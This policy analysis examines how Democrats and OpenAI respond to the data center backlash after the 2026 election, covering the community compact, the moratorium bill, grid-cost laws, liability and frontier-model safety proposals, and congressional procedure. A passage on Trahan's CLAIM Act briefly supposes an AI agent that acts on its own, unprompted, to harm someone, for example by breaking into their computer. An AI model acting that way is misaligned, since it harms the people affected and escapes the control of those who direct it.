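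The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* adds a reason to think the issue could widen the party's support. Most existing data centers are in urban areas, but developers plan to build most new ones in rural areas, where Democrats usually do badly. Fighting data centers could therefore bring urban and rural voters together.

But the poll doesn't quite support the proposal, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own communities, and Republicans are far less willing to stop construction everywhere. A moratorium also doesn't settle what should happen when it ends. Janine Yorio, chief executive of Community Digital Technologies, said in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* that a moratorium wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because people expect "to be brought along with the AI economy".

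Likely presidential candidates have been wary of Sanders's broader demand to stop developing AI that people can't control. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported it, and only one gave a direct answer. Thomas hasn't endorsed a moratorium either.

### Hauser's argument with AI safety advocates

Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, directed his advice at people who already want strict AI rules. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026), published in The American Prospect on 25 November, examines what follows if AI safety advocates believe their own warnings. Many of them, and many of their funders, think AI could cause human extinction.

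Hauser argues that in an emergency that serious, people accept even an imprecise solution if it deals with the main problem, almost regardless of side effects. Patients accept chemotherapy, for example, even though it damages hair, muscle and white blood cells. Russia destroyed its own food supplies in 1812 to starve Napoleon's army, and people knock down part of a building to contain a fire. Hauser concludes that safety advocates should be willing to give up some of their preferred policies.

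By this reasoning, a safety advocate shouldn't reject a data center moratorium merely because it would also stop some harmless projects, or because many of its supporters care more about water than extinction. The same reasoning would also count against insisting on a narrow safety law that doesn't limit the industry's growth.

The argument depends on whether the blunt measure would reduce the danger. Doctors accept the harm from chemotherapy because it kills cancer cells. A US moratorium on new data centers would leave the existing ones running, and companies might build abroad. A moratorium could also lose safety advocates the Republican votes they need for mandatory testing. Someone who expected these results could oppose a moratorium and still be terrified of AI.

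Hauser's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. If extinction is a serious possibility, a safety advocate who objects that a policy is crude also needs to explain why it wouldn't help or would block something better. Hauser also has an interest in the answer, since well-funded safety groups would be valuable allies for people fighting corporate power. The Guardrails Alliance already has supporters from both camps, so it would benefit from the same alliance.

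### OpenAI's community compact

On 4 November, soon after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group that technology companies fund, sent congressional Democrats a memo proposing three data center bills. According to MeriTalk, one would make sites that use 100 megawatts or more cover the full extra cost of their electricity, and the others deal with public subsidies and water use. The memo competed directly with the Guardrails memo for a similar audience and proposed much more specific legislation, but none of the bills, as MeriTalk describes them, would limit the companies' political power or let a town refuse a project.

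On 5 November, OpenAI published a National Community Compact of promises about its own data centers, and a separate set of policy proposals for governments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* describe the main terms:

| Subject | What OpenAI promises |
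|---|---|
| Electricity | To pay for all its power and the infrastructure needed to supply it, with financial guarantees in case a project shrinks or fails |
| Water | To write a water plan for each site, prefer cooling systems that use little water, and publish water and electricity use |
| Noise and construction | To publish construction plans and independent noise studies before a site opens and every year afterward |
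| Secrecy | To avoid nondisclosure agreements with public officials, except to protect security details, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information |
| Local voice | To hear residents while plans can still change, agree on a compact for each site, and report publicly every year |
| Jobs | To publish job estimates, work with unions and training providers, and report on hiring |

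The company also promised to use less power at peak times and to set local hiring goals where the workforce allows it.

The compact applies only to future sites that OpenAI both owns and operates, which may exclude much of its computing capacity. Oracle was to develop three of the five new sites that OpenAI (2025) announced in September 2025, and the other two were partnerships with SoftBank. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) notes that the compact also came after OpenAI's project with Oracle in Saline, Michigan, where residents have complained about the effect on the grid and water supply.

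Enforcement depends mostly on publicity. OpenAI wrote the terms and will report on its own compliance, and press accounts mention no penalty for breaking them. A few promises could be easier to enforce. A financial guarantee lets a utility collect money if OpenAI abandons a project. In Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power lets the utility cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, so the reduction doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Local compacts could also become enforceable if towns write them as contracts.

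There is a reasonable case for taking the compact at face value. It came two days after voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could, but OpenAI told Bass (2026), in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, that it had been working on the compact for months. OpenAI's earlier statements support this. Its *Stargate Community* (2026), from around the start of the year, promised that its sites would benefit the communities around them. OpenAI (2026) included energy and AI infrastructure in the policy agenda it published in June. It had also promised yearly public reports for its Ohio project.

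OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its word too. Bass cites figures from the research group Data Center Watch showing that local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A company that breaks its promises in one county will find it harder to build in the next. OpenAI has also asked governments to turn similar promises into law. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils framework for computing campuses in the US* reports that the company called voluntary commitments an important first step and wanted state regulators to make all large power users cover the costs they create. Such a rule would stop competitors from undercutting OpenAI by leaving those costs to other customers.

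In *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, OpenAI says host communities should have "a clear say", but residents get no veto, so the company can hear their objections and still build. The compact therefore falls well short of Thomas's demand for consent. It fits Climate Power's three principles fairly well, especially since OpenAI also asked Congress to restore tax incentives for clean electricity.

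### Lehane's essay on 2028

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, first made his case to Democrats and other politicians in private. DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, summarizing a Politico report, says he sent a memo to about six possible presidential candidates, some members of Congress, and other political figures. He warned that Democrats in particular could end up on the wrong side of the debate if they opposed the infrastructure AI needs.

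*OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Lehane's most dramatic warning, that a data center moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq". Many Democrats supported the Iraq war when it was popular, and it hurt them politically later. Lehane thinks a moratorium would look just as bad if the United States lost its lead in AI to China. The comparison can also be used against his argument, because one lesson Democrats took from Iraq was to be suspicious of urgent claims about a foreign threat.

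The public essay, which OpenAI published the day after the election, is more conciliatory. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) compares 2028 to 1932 and calls for a new social contract in the spirit of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. He argues that opposition to data centers helped Democrats in 2026 but won't be enough in 2028, when more voters will have used AI and the party will need something to offer them.

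Lehane also agrees with Thomas about why people oppose data centers. He writes that the buildings became a proxy for concerns about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control, "naturally and by design". The admission is useful because Lehane is on the other side, although "by design" implies that political organizers helped create the connection.

His polling supports his case less than he suggests. He reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development and 24% favor a pause. But the 66% includes 53% who want stronger safeguards and oversight. Together with those who favor a pause, 77% want more restraint than there is now, and only 13% want development to continue without stronger safeguards. According to Qazinform's *The AI debate is about to change*, he also cites a finding that 84% of voters expect AI to benefit the richest 1%, while 41% expect people like themselves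 to gain financially over the next five years.

Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center* reports that, on safety, Lehane favors enforceable standards, independent evaluations, public oversight and, in extreme cases, the ability to restrict or shut down an AI system. His economic proposals include tax incentives for training and ways for employees to share in ownership and profits. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute objects that these proposals don't oblige AI companies to share their wealth with workers or pay the costs of replacing them.

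### How well Thomas's prediction holds up

Eight days after the compact, Thomas predicted in Heatmap News that technology companies would embrace regulation while avoiding checks on their power. She said the companies would "continue down the path they're going". She was partly describing what they had already done, so OpenAI's announcements can't count as confirming her forecast.

That description is about half right. OpenAI did embrace regulation, and its election-week message sounded friendlier to Democrats than some of its earlier statements, such as its Ohio announcement, which thanked the Trump administration for its leadership. But in late October, National Memo's *Fearing Data Center Backlash, Tech Oligarchs Pour Millions Into GOP Campaign* (2026) listed OpenAI among the sources of millions of dollars for groups supporting Republican Senate candidates.

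Whether OpenAI is avoiding real checks depends on the kind of check. The compact leaves final decisions about construction with OpenAI and its existing regulators, and doesn't address political spending in its published terms. But a rule requiring every large data center to pay its full grid costs would be a real constraint on the industry, even if OpenAI could afford it. An independent evaluator with the power to stop a dangerous system would constrain the industry much more. Gil is more skeptical in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*, and sees policies that appear to answer public concerns while AI development continues at full speed.

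OpenAI's record on legislation gives some support to both views. Key4biz notes that it opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 but has recently become more open to outside oversight. A company gives up very little by publishing an essay. OpenAI would provide much stronger evidence against Thomas by supporting a specific bill with independent testing and penalties, without asking Congress to cancel stronger state laws. Representative Pramila Jayapal made the same complaint about AI super PACs in September, saying that they claim to want regulation but spend heavily to defeat candidates who would legislate it.

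### The party's response so far

No Democratic office appears to have publicly answered the Guardrails memo, so there is no direct evidence that it has changed anyone's plans. Offices rarely reply in public to advice from outside groups.

Some Democratic strategists think the party's message on AI is still unsettled. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who favored more AI regulation, announced after the election that it would put an initial $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI. Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, quotes the party data analyst David Shor calling AI "the birth of a new political issue". The group's co-founder Rob Flaherty said voters hadn't known whom to trust at the start of the election cycle, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. On that account,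 the Guardrails Alliance is right that Democrats have an opportunity, but their best message could still change.

Some possible presidential candidates have started with the part of the agenda that Thomas puts last. According to Fakti's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*, Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax leading AI companies to pay for retraining and higher unemployment benefits, and Senator Ruben Gallego wants an AI tax to fund public jobs for people whose work has been automated. Gavin Newsom is closer to Thomas's order. A commission he convened in California has proposed standards for safety testing, independent oversight and mandatory incident reporting at AI labs.

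## What accountability would mean in law and what Congress can pass

Congress met one of the Democrats' main campaign demands on data centers a month before their new majorities take office. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Most of the law speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines and other large projects. It also requires data centers to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, as CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports. Many Democrats had just won on that promise, so the accountability the memo wants from the next Congress now has to cover more than electricity bills.

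### Who pays for the power

States set the electricity rates that households pay, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it is unsettled whether the states or FERC make the rules for connecting a customer as large as a data center. The answer affects household bills, because if a utility builds a line for a data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, households can end up paying for a project that never opens.

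The Ratepayer Protection Act would have told state regulators to consider making data centers cover these costs. A regulator could fully comply by considering the idea and rejecting it. The House passed the bill in September by 417 votes to 3. The Western Journal's *Three Dems Voted to Shutdown Law Curbing Rising Electricity Costs* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries called it an "appropriate step forward" and that all three members who voted no were Democrats. Most House Democrats probably saw little reason to oppose the bill, since it did ratepayers no obvious harm and political rivals could easily have used a vote against a bill with that name in attack ads.

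Chuck Schumer's stated reason for blocking the bill in the Senate was that "not a single company has to comply with it". The election gave him another reason. Sherrod Brown was attacking the bill's Senate champion, Jon Husted, over data centers, and Democrats suspected that Republicans wanted to give Husted an achievement to run on. On 30 September, the bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Four Democrats voted for it.

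Schumer may have exaggerated how little the bill did. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported in July that the data center industry objected to late changes, which it would have had little reason to do if the bill did nothing. Still, Schumer was right that the bill left the decision to the states.

Schumer preferred two mandatory bills, according to *Democrats gear up to tank data center legislation* (Davidson, 2026). One was Senator Martin Heinrich's *GRID Savings Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would clarify FERC's authority over connecting very large power users to the grid and have it set standards for those connections. Heinrich tried to pass this bill in place of Husted's on 17 September, but Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, objected, according to *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*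 (CBS News).

The other was Senator Chris Van Hollen's. congress.wiki's *Power for the People Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill would charge data centers for their share of local grid upgrades and create a separate queue for connecting them that gives priority to projects that bring their own clean power. The summary also warns that new duties and deadlines could lead to rushed rules and lawsuits.

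Heinrich also wrote BAAJA with three others, and that law includes the kind of binding rules missing from the September bill. According to Heatmap, developers must pay for grid upgrades upfront, so other customers don't have to pay for them if a project fails. Data centers must also report their energy use to the federal government, and states can set stricter rules. Heatmap calls these the toughest electricity rules Congress has ever enacted for any type of power user. It cites an estimate from the research firm Rhodium Group that the rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise a project's total cost by 10%.

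Democrats were divided over the rest of the law. Schumer voted for it, but House Democratic leaders voted against it. House Democrats opposed it 165 to 46, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Critics objected to weaker environmental review and less say for Native American tribes. Senator Ed Markey called the law a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data center permits, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). The law makes gas pipelines easier to build and doesn't stop developers from running data centers on their own gas plants. Companies have announced more than 150 gigawatts of such plants, though only about 5 gigawatts are operating.

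Some Democrats who voted no argued that the party should have waited until January, when it could have negotiated as the majority. Democrats might have won better environmental terms then, but the bill would still have needed Trump's signature. Passing it now also let Trump sign the strictest federal data center rules so far, which weakens Democrats' claim that only they will make the companies pay.

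### The moratorium bill

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want Congress to stop construction before writing the rules. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt work on new AI data centers, and upgrades to existing ones, from the day it became law. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", but doesn't define that phrase. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. Those features are common in AI hardware, but the halt could also apply to a bank with unusually dense servers.

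The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws that:

- have the federal government review and approve AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- keep new data centers from raising utility bills, worsening climate change or harming the environment;
- let affected communities approve or reject each project;
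- bar government subsidies for new sites and require union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of these laws would also have to say expressly that the moratorium is over.

This comes closest of anything in Congress to what Shaunna Thomas means by accountability. It covers consent, safety and a share of the wealth, and leaves out only direct limits on the companies' political power. But the conditions are extremely hard to meet. No law can guarantee that AI will displace nobody, and people could argue for years about whether Congress had done enough.

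Ending the moratorium would also take a new law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. That means 41 senators could keep the moratorium in force indefinitely by blocking the law meant to replace it. Supporters might welcome that, since it would give the industry a strong reason to accept safety rules, but it should worry anyone who expects a short pause.

Enforcement under the bill would be limited. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but the bill sets no fines. The secretary could also make future permits depend on compliance, but most data centers need few federal permits that the department could withhold. Until 2029, the secretary will work for Trump, who wants more data centers.

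Newton makes the standard objection that AI companies will build elsewhere. The bill would partly address this by banning exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws, which would make moving abroad harder for companies that depend on American technology. The ban would probably also cut off close allies, since few countries require government approval of AI products or give every affected community a veto.

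The bill has few sponsors. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists nine House sponsors besides her as of June. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the bill in March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (WRTV, 2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. The election has made the bill less of a fringe position, but it is still far from having a majority.

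### Local consent and taxes

States and local governments hold most of the power to refuse a data center, because states control land use and hand much of that control to counties and towns through zoning. According to Heatmap, the vast majority of canceled projects fail because developers can't get a permit from a town, county or state. After local opposition, developers have canceled more than 100 projects this year, worth over $260 billion in planned investment. BAAJA doesn't change local zoning or stop states or towns from passing their own moratoriums.

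A federal right of consent would therefore change little in places that already have one, such as Frederick County, but would matter more where a state overrides its towns or a developer bypasses them. In Boulder City, Nevada, the city blocked a data center this summer, and the federal Bureau of Land Management then moved to let the developer build on federal land next door. This is rare so far. Heatmap reports that conservation advocates have found 17 applications to build on the bureau's land, compared with more than 2,800 data centers in development nationwide.

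A consent law would also have to specify whose consent counts. The moratorium bill refers only to "communities that would be affected", which could mean a town, a county, or everyone who shares a water supply or power grid. The town that gets the tax revenue may approve a project that its neighbors oppose.

Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio has a more modest plan for the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast reported on 3 December that he wants to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one "mega" bill. Limits on secrecy could give residents much more say over projects without creating a federal veto, because residents can't use their zoning powers against a project they haven't heard about.

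Democrats could also use the tax code to raise the cost of building data centers. The National Law Review reports that Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees want to scale back bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct much or all of the cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. A company that buys billions of dollars of chips saves a great deal by taking the deduction sooner. The Internal Revenue Service would enforce the change, so Congress wouldn't need to create a new regulator.

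The main objection is that bonus depreciation isn't specific to data centers. Scaling it back for everyone would also raise taxes on factories and farms that buy machinery. A narrower change would need a legal definition of an AI data center, and companies would look for ways to stay outside it.

### Rules for AI developers

The proposals on AI itself are mostly less finished than those on data centers. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has written two of the most detailed, and she describes one in her 1 December essay, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The table also draws on the National Law Review and, for the agency, on NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*.

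| Proposal and backer | What it asks of AI developers | Enforcement | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | To answer for harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it | Lawsuits under federal law | It works only after the harm |
| Updated FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | To give independent evaluators access inside the largest labs, and report near misses and serious safety incidents | The government could order fixes or pause a model | It could slow US companies while China's continue |
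| Safety framework (Senator Maria Cantwell) | To meet federal safety standards, pass independent audits before release, and report incidents | Binding standards | It is a set of six principles, so the details are open |
| 48-hour incident reports (House Democratic committee leaders) | To tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them | None yet, because it is a request to five companies | Companies can decline or define incidents narrowly |
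| New federal agency (Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed) | To answer to an independent regulator | The agency would enforce its own rules | It would take years to build, and the president would normally choose its leaders |

The CLAIM Act draft covers cases where an AI agent, in Trahan's words, "acts on its own and hurts" someone. A victim can sue a person who breaks into their computer, but may not know whom to sue if an AI agent does it without being told to. The draft would let the victim sue the developer, and it would leave state law in place. Developers could reasonably object that customers also shape what an agent does, by choosing its task and what it can access. A court would have to decide how to divide the blame between them.

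Two other proposals take a more traditional approach. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would treat AI like other products, so a developer could be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would give developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Republican interest makes liability one of the more promising subjects for a bipartisan bill, although the parties may want quite different versions.

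The history of social media regulation supports the liability approach. Newton points out that Congress spent years holding hearings about social media without passing a privacy law or changing the platforms' legal protections. Juries and state attorneys general eventually did more, including through a settlement with Meta worth roughly $17 billion. People can still use a right to sue when Congress and regulators fail to act. But a lawsuit needs a victim and a company able to pay, so it offers little protection from a disaster so large that no one is left to sue or the company can't cover the damages.

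Independent testing is meant to catch problems earlier, and the proposals differ most in who can stop a dangerous model. An audit only produces a report. The updated FRONTIER Act would let the government pause a model if the developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. The moratorium bill goes furthest. It would require laws that prohibit public release without federal approval, which comes closest to Thomas's demand for democratic control before deployment. But a company could still use an unapproved model internally, where evaluators working inside the lab would be more likely to see a problem.

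The Trump administration's main argument against such rules is that the United States would lose its lead over China. Trahan replies that California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) has been in force since January and the state still has many of the world's top AI companies. This is useful evidence against the claim that any rule at all drives companies away. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a federal power to pause models, which, if used, would cost companies far more than a transparency law.

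### Federal rules and state laws

Both parties have proposed national AI rules, but they disagree about how those rules should affect state laws. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which stops them. The National Law Review reports that Democratic proposals generally set a floor.

The dispute goes back to 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. According to Trahan, the White House then tried to add the same ban to a defense bill. When that failed too, Trump issued the December executive order against state AI laws.

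Some Republicans have since moved away from a complete ban. Blackburn's March 2026 draft would override certain state AI rules but let states protect people more than the federal law does. The draft's full name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

In June, Trahan was herself willing to trade away some state power. She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties for breaking the rules, according to Office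 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among the sponsors' reasons for the draft.

Many Democrats thought the House discussion draft of the Great American AI Act gave up too much. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the House Democratic commission on AI as saying the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers didn't expect it to get out of committee, because of opposition from Congress and parts of the industry. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act that summer.

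By December, Trahan was defending the state laws. She wrote in her essay that a ban would have erased California's law and New York's RAISE Act, and prevented Illinois from requiring annual independent audits of frontier AI labs. The change is understandable, since a member of the minority has to offer more in a negotiation than a member of the majority. But it also shows how Democrats could end up accepting preemption. They will need Republican votes in the Senate, and overriding state laws is the concession Republicans and the industry have most consistently wanted.

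The National Law Review calls congressional preemption "far less likely" now. But Democratic control of Congress doesn't cancel Trump's executive order, and his Justice Department can keep suing states.

### The complaint that Democrats have no plan

Newton's main worry is that Democrats know what they oppose and haven't agreed on what they want. He calls the first mistake of the social media debate "no coherent goal". Everyone wanted social media to be safe, but lawmakers never settled whether that meant less bullying, fewer scams, better privacy or less addictive design, and each of those needed a different law. He sees the same confusion over AI. (His fiancé works at Anthropic, which he discloses at the top of the column.)

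Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, points to a more recent failure in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026). In 2023, Senate leaders brought together AI executives, researchers and advocates for the AI Insight Forums, one of which Haven took part in. In 2024 Schumer published a "roadmap", which she says mostly advised committees to consider various concerns. No law followed. Haven puts more of the blame on lobbying than Newton does. A party can have a clear goal and still drop it when companies warn about jobs and national security.

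The many Democratic proposals give both of them plenty of evidence, and there are more. The National Law Review mentions a federal charter for AI companies like the ones banks have. According to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Sanders also wants to ban the development of superintelligence, and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York wants rules on how AI companies use personal data. Most of these proposals could coexist, but Democrats lack an order of priority, which matters because a Congress has two years and the president can veto its bills.

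In an essay that amounts to a reply, Trahan writes that Congress should start with catastrophic risk because the two parties already agree on much of it, and that Congress can't wait until after the 2028 election to address the risks. This gives Democrats a first bill, but it doesn't settle the questions that divide them most, such as whether to stop building data centers. Catastrophic risk is also the subject least related to the local complaints behind the ballot measures.

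Party leaders have promised action but given few details. In November, Schumer's spokeswoman said Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and were working on comprehensive legislation, and that they would have an agenda ready for January, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Schumer has also named rising electricity costs from data centers as a priority, though BAAJA now covers part of that issue. Neither Schumer nor Jeffries appears to have committed the party to a moratorium or to any particular AI bill.

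On 1 December Schumer defeated Van Hollen, who wrote the Power for the People Act, by 38 votes to 12 to remain the Senate Democrats' leader. Schumer said Democrats would bring up bills on "costs, chaos, corruption", a list that leaves out AI. NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reports that he pledged to focus on affordability and "government accountability", which is different from the AI and data center accountability the memo calls for. A win for Van Hollen might not have changed much at first, since he said he and Schumer had no big disagreement about the first hundred days.

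Democrats haven't settled who should write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI because so many existing committees deal with the subject. Van Hollen supported the idea, but Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders didn't immediately endorse it. A new committee could bring the proposals together, but it could also spend months repeating the forums of 2023.

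### How a safety bill could become law

The updated FRONTIER Act is probably the best test of what Congress can pass, because it has had a Republican sponsor and addresses the risk on which the parties agree most. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so Trahan must reintroduce hers after the new Congress convenes on 3 January. It would go through committee and then to the full House, where Democrats can provide the simple majority it needs without Republican votes.

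Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where opponents can block most bills by filibuster unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Smith and Worcester (2026), in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*, report that Democrats will hold 56 seats, so they need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat votes yes. The Ratepayer Protection Act failed at this stage.

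Four Republicans may be willing to support legislation. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told WFTV he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Cantwell is likely to replace him as chair, and her framework overlaps heavily with Trahan's bill. But Obernolte cosponsored an earlier, milder FRONTIER Act. Including a power to pause models could lose Trahan some of the Republican support that makes her bill more promising than the others.

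If the bill passes both chambers, Trump can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators, including 11 Republicans, and 290 House members. BAAJA, a major bipartisan victory that Trump supported, passed 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House, and neither vote would have been enough to override a veto.

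Almost any AI law before 2029 will need Trump's consent. He has repeatedly opposed binding federal limits on AI. But WPXI's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader* reports that after Schumer's election, Trump said Democrats "want to make deals, and we want to make deals too", while reminding them of his veto. Sanders told McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day". Newton cites Transformer's Shakeel Hashim, who predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

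Democrats could also attach the FRONTIER Act to a bill Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill or a government funding bill. Trump would then have to sign it or veto the whole package. Senators could still filibuster, and Republicans could demand something in return, including preemption, which the White House has already tried to add to a defense bill. This route works best for a short provision that few members feel strongly about.

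Schumer has mentioned another shortcut, budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain bills with a simple majority. The rules limit it to measures that mainly concern taxes, spending or debt. Democrats could use it to scale back bonus depreciation or tax AI companies, but a testing requirement wouldn't normally qualify. They could also abolish the filibuster, since a majority can change how the Senate applies its rules. Trump could still veto the bill in either case.

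### Hearings and subpoenas

Democrats don't need Trump's approval to investigate. In January they will control every committee and its power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. The National Law Review predicts that oversight will come before legislation, starting with hearings on safety incidents, model testing, competition and data. An early example is the House letter requesting reports within 48 hours, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Companies can refuse a letter much more easily than a subpoena.

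A hearing can put on the record facts that a company would rather not discuss. On 3 December, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that people had smuggled the company's advanced AI chips to China, according to an Associated Press report that Broadband Breakfast carried. Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath too, which would expose them to prosecution if they knowingly lied.

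But a committee can't order a company to test a model, stop building or pay a fine. If an executive defies a subpoena, Congress can ask a court to enforce it. Congress can also refer the case to Trump's Justice Department, which would decide whether to prosecute.

Investigations are more useful when someone else can act on the findings. Internal documents can help state attorneys general and private plaintiffs in court, and help a county board decide whether to believe a developer. The National Law Review advises AI companies to start cataloging safety incidents now and make sure their public statements about safety match their internal records.
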